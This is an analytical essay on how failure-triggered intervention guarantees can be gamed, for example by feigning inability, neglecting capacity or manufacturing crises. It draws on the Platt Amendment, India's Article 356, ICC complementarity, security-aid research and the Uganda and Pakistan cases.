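# Gaming failure-triggered intervention: feigned inability, neglected capacity and manufactured crises

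## What a failure-triggered guarantee is and who can game it

In September 1906, during an armed insurrection, Cuban president Tomás Estrada Palma and his whole cabinet resigned. The vice-president would not take the office, and the Cuban Congress could not choose a successor because too many members stayed away. In a message that December, now in the Miller Center's collection of presidential speeches, US president Theodore Roosevelt reported that the quorum had failed "by deliberate purpose of its members". By then an American governor was running the island, under a treaty in which Cuba had consented to US intervention if its own government proved inadequate.

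That treaty right is a failure-triggered guarantee, meaning a promise or right to step in that applies only when the responsible local institutions fail. The guarantor is the outside power that may or must step in. The protected party is the government or community whose failure would bring the guarantor in, and the trigger is the condition that must be met before the guarantor may act. Such guarantees exist in treaties, federal constitutions, international criminal law and the United Nations' doctrine on mass atrocities. Some are rights that the guarantor may leave unused, as in Cuba, and others are duties. For example, Article 355 of India's constitution requires the central government to protect every state against external aggression and internal disturbance.

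Comparing a failure-triggered guarantee with two simpler arrangements shows what the trigger adds. Under an unconditional right to intervene, the guarantor may come whenever it likes, so nobody needs to stage a collapse to make intervention lawful, but local self-government lasts only as long as the guarantor allows it. If the guarantor instead promises never to intervene, and everyone believes it, nobody can get its help by failing, but the population also gets no help from it when the government really does collapse. A failure-triggered guarantee keeps local rule in ordinary times and provides help in a disaster, but it also gives failure a consequence that somebody may want. A government may want its bills paid or its enemies prosecuted, a faction may want foreign troops, and a guarantor may want control. Gaming here means producing failure, or the appearance of it, because a guarantor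 stands ready to respond.

### Four triggers and what they count as failure

The International Criminal Court tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave international crimes, but only where states do not genuinely investigate or prosecute, a rule called complementarity. Article 17 of its *Rome Statute* contains the trigger. If a state is already handling a case, the court must leave it alone unless the state is "unwilling or unable genuinely to carry out the investigation or prosecution". To find unwillingness, judges look for proceedings meant to shield the suspect, or for unjustified delay or a lack of independence that does not fit with an intent to bring the suspect to justice. A state is unable if a "total or substantial collapse or unavailability" of its national judicial system prevents it from obtaining the accused or the evidence, or from otherwise carrying out its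 proceedings. A slow or underfunded court system does not obviously qualify.

However, both tests are exceptions to the protection a state gets by investigating or prosecuting. A state that opens no case has no such protection, so on the text alone the court could proceed without asking whether the state was able to hold the trial. More than twenty years after the court began work, *Clarifying Complementarity* calls Article 17 arguably the hardest provision in international criminal law to interpret.

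The 2005 World Summit Outcome, the UN General Assembly's *Resolution adopted by the General Assembly*, has a broader trigger. In paragraph 139, member states declared themselves ready to take collective action where a country's authorities are "manifestly failing" to protect people from genocide, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity and war crimes. Failure here depends on results, so authorities can meet the description whether they lack the means to protect people, lack the will or are doing the killing themselves. Peaceful means must also be inadequate, and action goes through the Security Council case by case, so member states did not commit themselves to act in any particular crisis.

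The Cuban trigger was looser still. Article III, reproduced in full in the National Archives' *Platt Amendment (1903)*, let the United States intervene to preserve Cuban independence, to maintain "a government adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty", and to discharge obligations from the peace treaty with Spain. The article contains no test of adequacy, no judge other than the United States and no time limit on intervention. A government could be inadequate long before it collapsed. The United States intervened under these terms in 1906, 1912, 1917 and 1920, and they remained in force until 1934.

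In India, the central government may take over a state under Article 356 of the Constitution once the President "is satisfied" that the state's government "cannot be carried on in accordance with the provisions of this Constitution". Failure here means constitutional breakdown, which can happen in a peaceful state if nobody in the legislature can form a government. A state can also have riots while its government remains lawful. The President may rely on a report from the state's Governor "or otherwise". When the Constituent Assembly debated the clause in August 1949, many members opposed letting the President act without a Governor's report because they feared for the states' autonomy. Some cited Hitler's use of constitutional provisions to build a dictatorship. One member replied that the President deserved trust and that state executives had historically been the ones to misuse power.

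The Constitution of India's *Article 365* provides another route to the same result. If a state fails to comply with a Union direction, the President may hold that constitutional breakdown has occurred. The guarantor can therefore issue an order and treat disobedience as the failure that triggers intervention. But a proclamation lapses after two months unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and it can ordinarily last no more than three years. The Supreme Court held in the Bommai case (1994) that courts can also review it. The Lok Sabha's *Supreme Court Judgement on Article 356* (2005), a ministerial answer, summarises the case.

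The four texts also differ in who decides that failure has happened. Judges decide for the International Criminal Court, and a council of states with their own interests decides under the World Summit doctrine. In Cuba the guarantor decided, as it does in India, though Parliament and the courts there can undo the decision.

### Why help depends on failure

The usual justification for such triggers is subsidiarity, the principle that a higher authority should act only where a lower one cannot do so adequately. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal, in *Subsidiarity* (2025), describes it as a rebuttable presumption in favour of the more local unit, with the burden of argument on whoever wants to centralise. An essay from E-International Relations distinguishes negative subsidiarity, which forbids unnecessary action at the higher level, from positive subsidiarity, which requires action there when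 the smaller units cannot achieve the end themselves. A failure-triggered guarantee combines the two, because the guarantor stays out while local institutions work and intervenes when they stop working.

Follesdal traces an early version of the idea to the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who gave the family the primary responsibility for people unable to care for themselves, then the community, and the ruler only when the community was unable. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 contains a modern version. As Comment quotes it, the European Community was to act, outside its exclusive powers, only where the aims "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States". Follesdal's own definition is more permissive, since it lets the central unit take over a task whenever it would do it more efficiently or effectively. A failure trigger is stricter than this definition because it does not let the guarantor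 step in merely because it would govern better.

Follesdal lists critics' objections that subsidiarity shields wicked regimes and hinders collective responses to human rights disasters. The answer depends partly on whom the presumption in favor of local authority is meant to serve. Some conceptions protect the local unit's immunity for its own sake. Others, which Follesdal finds easier to justify, value local authority for how it benefits individuals. On the second view, the guarantee belongs to the residents, and a government that feigns failure is giving up a protection it holds on their behalf.

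The presumption for local rule also makes gaming possible. Evidence of failure rebuts that presumption, and the local government holds most of the evidence, including budgets, staffing records and case files. Anyone who wants the guarantor to intervene has a reason to shape the evidence, and anyone with enough armed men or legislative seats can create more of it.

### Whose interests are at stake

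The protected party usually consists of several groups with different aims: a government, one or more factions competing with that government, and a population that may side with neither.

Whether a government fears or welcomes a guarantor's intervention depends on what the guarantor will do, and to whom. A failure trigger works as intended when governments see intervention as a penalty and perform in order to avoid it. The legal scholar William Burke-White argues in *Proactive Complementarity (Revisited)* that because most states do not want the International Criminal Court to supplant their own courts, the threat of an international prosecution can push them into holding trials at home. But a government can also benefit from intervention. According to *The Political Realities of Complementarity*, a book review on Völkerrechtsblog, the international court set up for Sierra Leone came to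 serve as cover for a government that could "free ride" on its prosecutions without supporting domestic ones.

A faction such as an opposition party or a rebel army may prefer a period of foreign rule to another term under its rivals, particularly if the foreigners are likely to hold a new election. The population wants protection and generally wants to govern itself, and a staged breakdown takes away both. But people may still welcome a guarantor against their own abusive government.

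Guarantors have mixed motives too. Two weeks before the takeover in Cuba, Roosevelt wrote in *The President to Acting Secretary of State Bacon* (Office of the Historian, 1906) that the United States had to act "to protect American interests by fulfilling American obligations to Cuba". The treaty that obliged Cuba to accept intervention also obliged it to sell or lease land for American naval stations. In the December message, Roosevelt said that the United States wanted nothing from Cuba except its prosperity and good order. He then warned that the island could not remain independent if the "insurrectionary habit" took hold, so whoever triggered the intervention in Havana put every Cuban's independence at risk.

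### Moral hazard and hidden information

The two ideas that explain most of this behaviour are usually illustrated with insurance. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care, or more risk, when someone else bears part of the loss. Suppose the owner of a house worth $300,000 can spend $1,000 to fix faulty wiring, which would cut the chance of the house burning down from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. The repair saves $1,500 in expected losses, so an uninsured owner who compares the cost with the saving will make it. A fully insured owner saves nothing and may leave the wiring alone. If the policy leaves the owner with a fifth of any loss, the repair saves the owner only $300, which is still less than it costs. The owner would have to bear more than two-thirds of any loss for the saving to exceed the cost.

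The insurer cannot see the wiring. If it could, it would demand the repair or charge more for the policy. Economists call this kind of problem hidden action when the insurer does not observe what the owner does or fails to do, such as skipping the repair. They call it hidden information when the owner knows a fact that the insurer does not, for instance that the jewellery on the claim form never existed.

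Failure-triggered guarantees have both problems, and one that ordinary insurance mostly lacks, which is that the guarantor may gain from a failure. An insurer loses money when a house burns, but a guarantor responds to failure by governing the territory, and that control can be worth having. If the guarantor can also decide for itself whether a failure has occurred, it needs to be watched as closely as those it covers.

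### Four ways to game the trigger

| Way of gaming | Who gains | Who pays | What is hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport ability (feigned inability) | A government that avoids a cost or has its rivals dealt with | The guarantor, and people who wait longer for help | Information: what the government could do |
| Neglect ability (neglected capacity) | Current leaders and taxpayers, who spend the money elsewhere | The guarantor, and later residents if help is late or poor | Action: upkeep that nobody did |
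| Cause failure from inside (manufactured crisis) | A faction, or a government about to lose power | The population first, then the guarantor | Action: who caused or worsened the breakdown |
| Cause or declare failure from above (manufactured crisis) | The guarantor, or its local allies | The local government and the population | Action if the guarantor causes the failure, information if it misdescribes one |

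Feigned inability means claiming to be unable to do a task that one could do. Neglected capacity is ability that someone never developed, or let decline, because they could rely on a guarantor. A manufactured crisis is a breakdown that someone causes, worsens or misrepresents to trigger the guarantee.

These forms call for different kinds of detection. An inspector with access to the courts, the treasury and the barracks could expose feigned inability, because the failure is not real. In a case of neglect, the courts really are empty and the levees really are weak, and only the history of how they got that way would reveal the neglect. A crisis started from inside is also real, and people may be dying in it while investigators work out who started it. When the guarantor is the one gaming the guarantee, the inspector may work for the guarantor.

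Feigning inability and manufacturing a crisis are deliberate, but neglect may not be. A legislature that cuts its flood-defence budget every year may never discuss the fact that the national government would pay for rebuilding, but its cuts can still be larger than they would have been if it had expected to pay itself.

### Inability, unwillingness and honest requests

Three other situations resemble gaming. In true inability, the local institutions cannot do the task even with as much effort as one could reasonably ask of them. In open unwillingness, they could do it but say plainly that they will not. In an honest request for help, they describe their capacity accurately and ask the guarantor to supply what they lack.

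A government has held no trials for a massacre in a border province, where the courthouse has closed, and now asks an international court to take the cases. The judges may have fled, making a trial impossible. Ministers may have decided not to prosecute and be happy to let others do it. The government may be able to run a poor trial and sincerely want a better one. Or it may have competent judges in the capital and prefer that foreigners take on the expense and danger. These situations differ in what the government could have done and why it didn't, but the court can't learn either from the closed courthouse, the missing trials or the letter of request, which are the same in all four.

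Better records would help only up to a point, because whether a state counts as "unable" depends partly on how much sacrifice the guarantor may expect of it. A state might be able to hold the trials if it moved a tenth of its army's budget to the courts. Motives can also be mixed, since ministers can be short of judges and also welcome an excuse not to hold the trials.

The Cuban case has this ambiguity. In *Consul-General Steinhart to the Secretary of State*, the American consul-general in Havana warned Washington of a coming "absence of legal power" because the president would not continue even if the disturbances stopped at once, the vice-president would not take over, and the ministers would resign before either question arose. Cuba was indeed about to have no government, but Article III let the United States land troops without first determining whether Cuba's leaders were unable or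 unwilling to govern.

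## Claiming to be unable in order to pass on a cost

An inspection can expose feigned inability, but a guarantor cannot afford to inspect every claim. Suppose a government must drive an armed group out of a border district. The government knows how many reliable soldiers it has and which officers would obey the order. Without an inspection, the guarantor knows only that the armed group is still there and that the government says its army is too weak.

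If the guarantor believes that the government is unable to do a task, it sends money or troops, and the government saves the cost. Some governments may want more than the saving, as critics say of Uganda's claim of inability at the International Criminal Court, but the saving alone is motive enough.

### Checking claims when checks are expensive

Economists call this problem costly state verification. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models two parties who want to share a risk. One has an uncertain income, which the other can learn only through a costly audit. Without an audit, the payment cannot depend on that income, because the informed party would report whichever figure let it pay least. If audits cannot be random, the best contract therefore sets a fixed payment and requires an audit only when the informed party says its income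 was too low to pay. Ordinary debt works this way, since a firm pays its lenders a fixed sum and opens its books only if it defaults. Under a guarantee with the same structure, governments would normally do the task and submit to inspection only when they asked to be excused.

Townsend also showed that auditing every such claim can be wasteful. If every lie is exposed and the liar loses everything, lying is so much worse than telling the truth that the parties can skip a few audits at random without making lying worthwhile. Mookherjee and Png (1989), in *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution*, found that under very general conditions the best policy audits some reports at random and rewards people whose audited reports are true. A guarantor could likewise give extra help to governments whose inability an audit confirmed.

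There are often too few inspectors to check every claim. In *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024) studied a funder that can audit only some of its applicants, all of whom want as much as they can get. Their solution combines targeted random audits with deliberate departures from the ideal allocation. For a guarantor, that might mean sending some governments less than they need so that others gain less by exaggerating.

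### How often the guarantor has to audit

Let C be what the task costs the government. If the government falsely claims to be unable, the guarantor audits it with probability a. An audit exposes the lie, and the government must then do the task and also pay a penalty F. Feigning therefore costs a(C + F) on average, while honesty costs C. Feigning pays when

a < C / (C + F).

If the task costs 10 and the penalty is also 10, the threshold is 10/20, so the guarantor has to audit at least half of all claims to deter feigning. With a penalty of 40, the threshold falls to 10/50, or one claim in five. At an audit rate of 30 per cent, a feigning government would expect to lose 15 under the heavier penalty but only 6 under the lighter one, which is less than the 10 it would spend on the task.

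The guarantor also has to keep auditing. If audits deter all feigning, every audit will find an honest claim, which gives a guarantor short of money a reason to stop. Governments that notice can then feign inability with little risk of being caught. Unless the guarantor can commit to an audit rate in advance, some feigning will probably persist.

In Townsend's model, a harsh enough penalty could bring the audit rate close to zero, but the model assumes that audits never err. Real auditors make mistakes. Slemrod and a co-author (1988) pointed out that even taxable income, as an auditor would assess it, is partly random, because the details of the tax code are vague and auditors' judgments vary. Whether a state is "unable" is a vaguer question than how much someone earned.

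Suppose auditors miss 20 per cent of the feigning governments they audit and wrongly judge 10 per cent of the truly unable ones to be able. To deter feigning, the guarantor must now audit often enough that 0.8a(C + F) is at least C. In the table, the cost of the task stays at 10 while the penalty rises.

| Penalty | Audit rate needed if audits never err | Audit rate needed with these errors | Chance that a truly unable government is penalised | Its average loss |
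|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 62.5% | 6.25% | 0.63 |
| 40 | 20% | 25% | 2.5% | 1.00 |
| 190 | 5% | 6.25% | 0.63% | 1.19 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 190 eliminates nine out of ten audits. But it nearly doubles the average loss to governments that told the truth and concentrates that loss on very few of them. About one in 160 truly unable governments would have to pay 19 times the cost of a task it could not do. A government that knows this may decide not to ask for help, even if its population needs help.

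### Weakness as a bargaining position

An audit can help expose a false claim of inability, but a government can also benefit from real weakness. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that weakness can be a strength in bargaining. If a negotiator is unable to concede, the other side must either concede or go without an agreement. Schelling argued that, similarly, a government that cannot collect taxes or hold its country together politically may receive aid that it would not get if it controlled its own resources.

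Suppose a government's collapse would cost the guarantor 100 in refugees and regional war, and 30 in aid would prevent it. The government truthfully warns that it will fall without the money. The guarantor has a reason to pay even if it knows everything the government knows, and an audit would only make the warning more convincing. To resist, the guarantor would have to be willing to let the government fall or find a way to protect the population without it. A false report of inability, by contrast, works only if the guarantor doesn't know the truth, so a good audit defeats it.

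In practice a government can mix the two by exaggerating how close it is to collapse, or by warning of a danger that it could itself remove. *Security Aid and the Counterterrorism Racket* (Boutton 2015) describes some recipients of American security aid as racketeers that use the threat of terrorism to extract money from donors. One example is Yemen under President Ali Abdullah Saleh. American aid rose after al-Qaeda bombed the USS Cole there in 2000, and the United States cut it in 2005. Boutton thinks Saleh probably learned from the cut that without al-Qaeda the United States saw Yemen as just another poor country. Prisoners then escaped in mysterious circumstances, and Saleh made amnesty deals with the leaders of al-Qaeda's local branch, which Boutton interprets partly as ways to get security assistance. A Yemeni official later called the branch's attempts to bomb American airliners in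 2009 and 2010 "a blessing for us". The remark shows that the government profited from the threat, but it does not prove that Saleh let the prisoners go.

### Does security aid reward failure?

Among the arrangements researchers have studied statistically, military aid to countries that host terrorist groups is the closest to a failure-triggered guarantee. No treaty obliges the donor to pay, but it gives the aid because local forces have not removed the group, and the government can expect less aid once they succeed.

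*Transnational Terrorism, US Military Aid, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, 2011) models this as a game between a donor, a host government and a terrorist group. In each round the donor chooses how much aid to send, and the host then negotiates with the group, defends itself or attacks. Aid helps the host fight, but it stops when the group is gone, so the host has little reason to eliminate the group. The donor may keep paying even when it sees this happening, because the aid still keeps the host from falling to the terrorists or reaching a settlement with them that would hurt the donor.

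Bapat tested the argument on data from 1997 to 2006. American military aid was associated with 59 per cent longer survival for terrorist groups in the recipient country, and 83 per cent longer where the recipient's foreign policy was close to Washington's. One weakness of the test is that it used a single aid figure for each group, the highest in the group's lifetime. Another is that it relied on the recipient's population and type of regime to isolate the effect of aid, and later research found that both can affect a group's survival directly.

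Kim, Li and Sandler (2021), in *Resident Terrorist Groups, Military Aid, and Moral Hazard*, repeated the analysis with yearly data on up to 487 groups between 1990 and 2013, and added Britain, France and Germany as donors. They counted a group as failed if police or soldiers defeated it or if it splintered. Compared with no aid, an average amount of aid lengthened a group's expected life by 30 to 35 per cent when the donor was the United States, Britain or France, and by 128 per cent when it was Germany. With the groups' actual average lifespan as the baseline, the increases for the four donors ranged from 62 to 110 per cent. Because the estimates vary so widely and only 69 groups failed in the whole period, the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

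Two of their other findings are relevant to why hosts hold back. Aid from other countries partly offset the main donor's effect in the British, French and German cases, perhaps because that aid depended less on the terrorist group's survival. Sharing the donor's foreign policy had a marginal effect for the United States and none for the other three, which weakens Bapat's suggestion that donors are especially forgiving towards their friends.

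Boutton tries to identify which governments exploit the aid. Boutton (2014), in *US foreign aid, interstate rivalry, and incentives for counterterrorism cooperation*, modelled how long terrorism lasted and how much of it there was. American aid was associated with less terrorism in countries that had no rival state and with more in countries that had at least one. Boutton's explanation is that a government facing a rival spends the money on arming against it and plays up the terrorist threat to keep the money coming. The contrast matters because, if aid simply didn't work, there would be no obvious reason for it to be associated with less terrorism in countries without a rival. Boutton (2019), in *Of terrorism and revenue*, found that aid also increased terrorist activity in personalist dictatorships, where a ruler needs outside income to pay off supporters who might otherwise stage a coup.

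### Aid may follow the threat

The same correlations would appear if donors sent aid where terrorism was hardest to defeat. There is good evidence that the United States does something like this. Boutton and Carter's *Fair-Weather Allies?* (2014) found that American aid depended strongly on whether the terrorists in a country directly threatened the United States. Long insurgencies in Colombia, Peru and the Philippines drew little attention from Washington until they endangered American interests. For sub-Saharan Africa, *Does counterterrorism militarize foreign aid?* argues that a government receives more military aid when terrorist groups attack inside its territory. A group that was hard to defeat would then attract aid for years even if no one had protected it.

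Researchers have tried to get around the problem of reverse causation by looking for changes in aid unrelated to the recipient. Kim and colleagues used the donor's total government spending, which affects how much aid it can send but should not affect a terrorist group abroad. But this spending is the same for every recipient in a given year, so it may also reflect anything else that changed that year, such as the wars that followed the September 2001 attacks. *Paying Them to Hate US* (2020) used quasi-random variation in American military aid to 173 countries between 1968 and 2014. It too found that more aid made a recipient more likely to produce anti-American terrorism, so reverse causation is probably not the whole explanation.

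But aid could cause terrorism without any government feigning anything. Boutton (2021), in *Military Aid, Regime Vulnerability and the Escalation of Political Violence*, proposes that aid encourages insecure leaders to shut their opponents out of power, since they expect more aid to help them contain the violent reaction. Such a leader is reckless, but may be telling the truth about being unable to control the violence.

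The donor may not be deceived either. Brekhov, in *Foreign Aid and Policy Concessions* (2026), treats aid as a way to stabilise the recipient's income. When two governments have conflicting interests, an efficient bargain can include some diversion of the money, so more aid can go with less cooperation even though both sides understand the arrangement. These studies show that governments have a motive to feign inability and that the results fit the motive, but none measures feigned inability itself, which is the difference between what a government could have done and what it said it could do.

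### Pakistan

A donor that suspects a state of feigning inability still has to decide whether to punish that state. *Economic Sanctions, Transnational Terrorism, and the Incentive to Misrepresent* (Bapat, De la Calle and colleagues) examines this choice when a state that says it cannot stop the terrorists it hosts may be secretly sponsoring them. Sanctions reduce a sponsor's ability to help the group, but they also make it harder for a state that is telling the truth to fight it.

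Their model measures state capacity on a scale from 1 to 2. Suppose that in a state at 1.5, terrorists with neither help nor opposition from the state would succeed 30 per cent of the time. A sponsor raises their chance to 45 per cent, and sanctions cut it to 15. A genuine host holds their chance down to 20 per cent, and sanctions raise it to 60. If defeating the terrorists is worth 1, the trade lost through sanctions is worth 0.27 in the paper's illustrative figures. Punishing a real sponsor therefore gains only 0.03, while punishing a real host by mistake loses 0.67. The donor would have to be about 96 per cent sure that the state was a sponsor before sanctions were worthwhile. A mistaken penalty cost the government money in the audit example, but here it makes the state even less able to stop the terrorists.

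The model implies that a donor will rarely punish very weak states, which could not do much for terrorists, or very strong ones, whose trade is too valuable. States of middling strength have the best chance of passing for hosts and the highest risk of sanctions. American sanctions on 85 countries between 1970 and 2005 broadly fit this pattern, and the number of attacks on American interests in a country made no significant difference. The data include sanctions that the United States justified on other grounds, such as drug trafficking in Syria's case. They are also evidence of how the United States reacts to uncertainty, but are little evidence of how often governments feign inability.

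Pakistan is the paper's main example of a state in the middle. After September 2001 the United States offered it substantial aid if it cooperated and threatened it with isolation and force if it did not. Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, chose to cooperate. American forces used Pakistani bases, and the Pakistani army attacked Taliban strongholds. By 2004 the Taliban had regrouped and were launching attacks from the tribal areas along the Afghan border.

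One explanation is that Pakistan was doing what it could. Thousands of its soldiers died fighting the Taliban, Musharraf survived several assassination attempts, and the state had never fully controlled the tribal areas. If so, the right response was more aid. But leaked documents and intelligence reports indicated that Pakistani officials had warned al-Qaeda members of coming American drone strikes, and that the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, had helped fighters cross the border and chosen not to arrest them. In 2011 American forces found Osama bin Laden living less than a mile from a prestigious Pakistani military academy. Bapat and colleagues conclude that the later evidence gives some support to the view that Pakistan sponsored militants, but that outsiders may never know what it did with the aid.

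India faced the same problem after gunmen attacked its parliament in December 2001. Pakistan denied involvement, Musharraf promised a crackdown and the police made many arrests. India appeared to accept the explanation. When attackers struck hotels in Mumbai in 2008, Pakistan again blamed groups outside its control, but this time India suspended talks on trade and territory. The arrests after 2001 suggest that Pakistan could act against some militants when it wanted to, but they don't establish that it could have cleared the tribal areas, where the army would have had to fight for the territory.

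Boutton suggests that Pakistan could have had a motive to spare some militants without sympathizing with them. Pakistan feared having to face India without American support, and armed groups on the Afghan border gave the United States a reason to stay. The generals could then have fought the groups that attacked Pakistan and spared the ones that kept the Americans interested. However, an army with too few troops might also fight only the groups that attacked it, so even a clear pattern of selective action would not show whether Pakistan was unable or unwilling to fight the others.

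The evidence also fits a state whose institutions were working against each other. If a president sincerely orders an arrest and an intelligence officer warns the suspect, the president is unable to carry out the policy because the intelligence service is unwilling to. An auditor would have to decide whose ability counts as Pakistan's. Cutting off aid would punish both the officers protecting the Taliban and the soldiers fighting it.

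## Claiming to be unable in order to have rivals prosecuted

A government that feigns inability may want to have its rivals prosecuted as well as to avoid a burden. If the guarantor is a criminal court, it helps by trying particular people, and the government may care a great deal who they are. An international prosecution leads other states to see the accused as war criminals, makes it harder for mediators to offer them a share of power, and may keep them out of elections. A president fighting a rebellion could therefore want foreign judges to take the case even if judges at home could hear it.

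### How a self-referral works

Under Article 14 of the International Criminal Court's statute, any member state may ask the prosecutor to investigate a "situation" in which crimes appear to have taken place. A self-referral is a state's request to investigate a situation on its own territory. A situation usually covers a whole conflict, including everyone who fought in it, and the prosecutor decides whom to charge. The legal scholar Sophie Rigney notes that the court's rules require the request to be in writing but give no guidance on its scope. A government can therefore submit a request that mentions only its enemies.

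Judges can still reject any case that results. Under Article 17 of the *Rome Statute*, they first ask whether any state has investigated or prosecuted the case, and only then whether that state is unwilling or unable. If no state has acted, the case can go ahead regardless of the quality of the country's courts, as long as it is grave enough and no court has already tried the suspect for the same conduct.

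The court's appeal judges settled this order of questions only in 2009. By then, Uganda, the first state to refer itself, had presented its request as a case of inability.

### Uganda and the Lord's Resistance Army

President Yoweri Museveni's government made the referral on 16 December 2003. It named the Lord's Resistance Army (LRA), a rebel group under Joseph Kony that had fought Museveni since the late 1980s and had abducted tens of thousands of people, many of them children. *In the shadow of Kwoyelo's trial* (Oola, 2015) summarises the government's argument that Uganda could not arrest the LRA's leaders because the group was operating mainly from Sudan, although Uganda seemed otherwise able and willing to try them. Oola, who helped defend an LRA commander in Uganda, writes as a critic of both the government and the court.

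Uganda had real difficulty defeating the LRA. *Jus Pro Bello* (Bocchese, 2018) reports that Sudan agreed in March 2002 to let the Ugandan army attack LRA bases on part of its territory. The resulting offensive ended in November 2003 with mixed results. An army of at least 40,000 had failed to destroy a force of about 1,500, which struck quickly and then withdrew. But the border alone no longer explained why Kony was free, because Ugandan troops could now cross it.

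The argument also fitted Article 17 badly. Under that article, a state counts as unable to obtain a suspect only if its judicial system has collapsed or is unavailable, but Uganda's courts were open. The International Criminal Court could not make the arrests either, because it has no police and relies on states to catch suspects. Its warrants would oblige other member states to hand Kony over, but Sudan was not a member.

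Oola reports evidence that Luis Moreno-Ocampo, the court's first prosecutor, had already asked Uganda to refer the war, so he may not have needed much persuading. Audits deter false claims of inability only if the auditor wants to find them, and a new court that needs its first case might not want to.

Before the referral, Ugandan officials had worried about what an investigation would mean for their own soldiers. To fight the LRA, the government had moved more than 1.8 million people into camps, and Oola cites estimates that more of them died from the living conditions there than from direct armed violence. Soldiers had also killed, raped and tortured civilians. The court later renamed the referral the "situation in northern Uganda", a title that covered the army's conduct as well as the rebels'. However, the court's investigators travelled in the region with Ugandan state agents, including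 members of a military intelligence unit known for torturing suspects. In October 2005 the court unsealed warrants for five LRA commanders (Kony, Vincent Otti, Okot Odhiambo, Raska Lukwiya and Dominic Ongwen) but issued none for government forces.

In 2006 the Ugandan government began peace talks with the LRA in Juba, in southern Sudan, and asked the court to defer the warrants so that it could deal with the commanders at home. This did not strictly contradict the referral, since commanders who accepted a peace deal might surrender, and Uganda would not have to catch them. Moreno-Ocampo refused. The LRA's leaders said they would not sign a final agreement until the warrants were withdrawn, and they never signed one. In December 2008 Uganda attacked their camps.

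Bocchese concludes from the prosecutor's refusal that a government cannot credibly offer amnesty to people whom a foreign court insists on trying, so a referral commits it to continuing the war. That suits a president who wants to keep fighting and needs a reason to give mediators, but it becomes a problem if the president later wants a settlement.

Only one of the five commanders, Dominic Ongwen, has stood trial. He surrendered to American special forces in the Central African Republic in 2015, and the court later convicted him on 61 charges and sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as TRT World's *Dominic Ongwen* recounts. Otti, Odhiambo and Lukwiya are dead. Kony was still at large on 12 November 2026, according to the *International Criminal Court case tracker*.

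In September 2025 the court held a hearing on the charges against Kony, its first in a suspect's absence. Observador's *Tribunal Penal Internacional inicia audiência à revelia contra líder ugandês* (2025) reports that his defence called the hearing an enormous waste of time and money, while prosecutors said it would speed up a trial if he were caught. Lawyers for 5,795 victims asked the judges to confirm the charges. That November the judges confirmed all 39, which cover crimes between July 2002 and December 2005. According to TRT World's *ICC confirms 39 war crimes charges against Ugandan warlord Joseph Kony*, they cannot try Kony unless he is present, and nobody knows whether he is alive. The court has therefore also failed, for two decades, to overcome the obstacle that Uganda cited in 2003.

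### Uganda's own trial of Thomas Kwoyelo

In 2009 the Ugandan army captured Thomas Kwoyelo, an LRA colonel, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The LRA had abducted him when he was 13. Uganda had created a war crimes division within its High Court in 2008, and prosecutors brought Kwoyelo before it in 2010. He eventually faced 93 counts. Uganda's claim of inability looks doubtful if it could capture an LRA commander in a neighbouring country and try him in its own courts.

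But Kwoyelo ranked below the five men named in the international warrants, and Kony escaped the offensive in which the army caught Kwoyelo. The division that tried Kwoyelo did not exist in 2003, and Uganda did not add the Rome Statute's crimes to its own law until 2010.

The trial itself was also very slow, and Nanyunja and Nortje (2023) explain why in *Justice Delayed but not Denied*. Kwoyelo applied for amnesty, and the Supreme Court did not rule on the matter until April 2015. The two sides argued over whether customary international law applied in a Ugandan court. The judges had little experience of international criminal law and had to work out how victims could take part and how to protect witnesses. The division confirmed the charges in August 2018, convicted Kwoyelo in August 2024 and sentenced him to 40 years in prison that October.

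Those fifteen years suggest that Ugandan judges would have struggled with an LRA trial in 2003. But the government had claimed only that it could not catch the suspects, and difficulty in trying them does not support that claim.

The referral may also have been a way around Uganda's amnesty law, which Parliament had passed over Museveni's opposition and which took effect in 2000. The law entitled any LRA fighter who gave up the rebellion to avoid prosecution, but it did not protect the top commanders from an international warrant. Whether or not Museveni intended this, Uganda's "inability" to try a rebel who surrendered would have been partly the result of its own legislature's choice.

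Kwoyelo's case could not have gone to the international court because, Nanyunja and Nortje write, his alleged crimes took place before 2002, when the court's jurisdiction begins, and his role was not grave enough. Ongwen's surrender in 2015 is a better test of what Uganda wanted. By then it had a special court and a suspect in custody, but it let him go to The Hague. In *Between Disdain and Dependency*, published by Justice in Conflict, the scholar Mark Kersten argues that Museveni preferred an international trial because it kept the prosecutors reliant on Uganda's help and so unlikely to investigate its army. An innocent explanation is that Uganda, as a member state, had a legal duty to cooperate with the court, which had wanted Ongwen for ten years.

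### Why a state need not even pretend

Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, is one of the few suspects to have accused his own government of exaggerating its inability to prosecute. The Democratic Republic of Congo referred itself to the International Criminal Court (ICC) in 2004. In October 2007 it surrendered Katanga on charges over an attack on the village of Bogoro, and a military prosecutor in Kinshasa closed the Congolese proceedings against him so that the international case could go ahead. Katanga challenged that case in February 2009, arguing that Congo could try him itself, as the ICC's *The Appeals Chamber upholds the decision on the admissibility of the case* (2009) records.

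Congo replied that it had never properly investigated Bogoro because it lacked the capacity. Katanga answered that Congolese courts had proved fully able to try international crimes, and that judges, not governments, decide whether a state is unable. The trial judges instead found Congo unwilling to prosecute, in a sense that Article 17 does not list, because it wanted Katanga brought to justice in another court.

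In the ICC's judgment of 25 September 2009, the appeal judges allowed the case against Katanga to go ahead without deciding whether Congo was unwilling or unable to prosecute him. Article 17 protects a case that a state "is" investigating or "has" investigated, and the exceptions for unwillingness and inability refer back to those proceedings. Congo had no proceedings against Katanga when the trial judges heard his challenge, so the exceptions did not apply. The judges added that Katanga's reading would leave some crimes without any trial, because the ICC would have to stand aside even when a state was able to prosecute but had no intention of doing so.

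Congo had closed its own file on Katanga, and Article 17 also blocks a case if a state has investigated it and decided not to prosecute. But the judges held that closing a file in order to surrender the suspect is not such a decision. Otherwise, handing a suspect to the court would stop the court from trying him.

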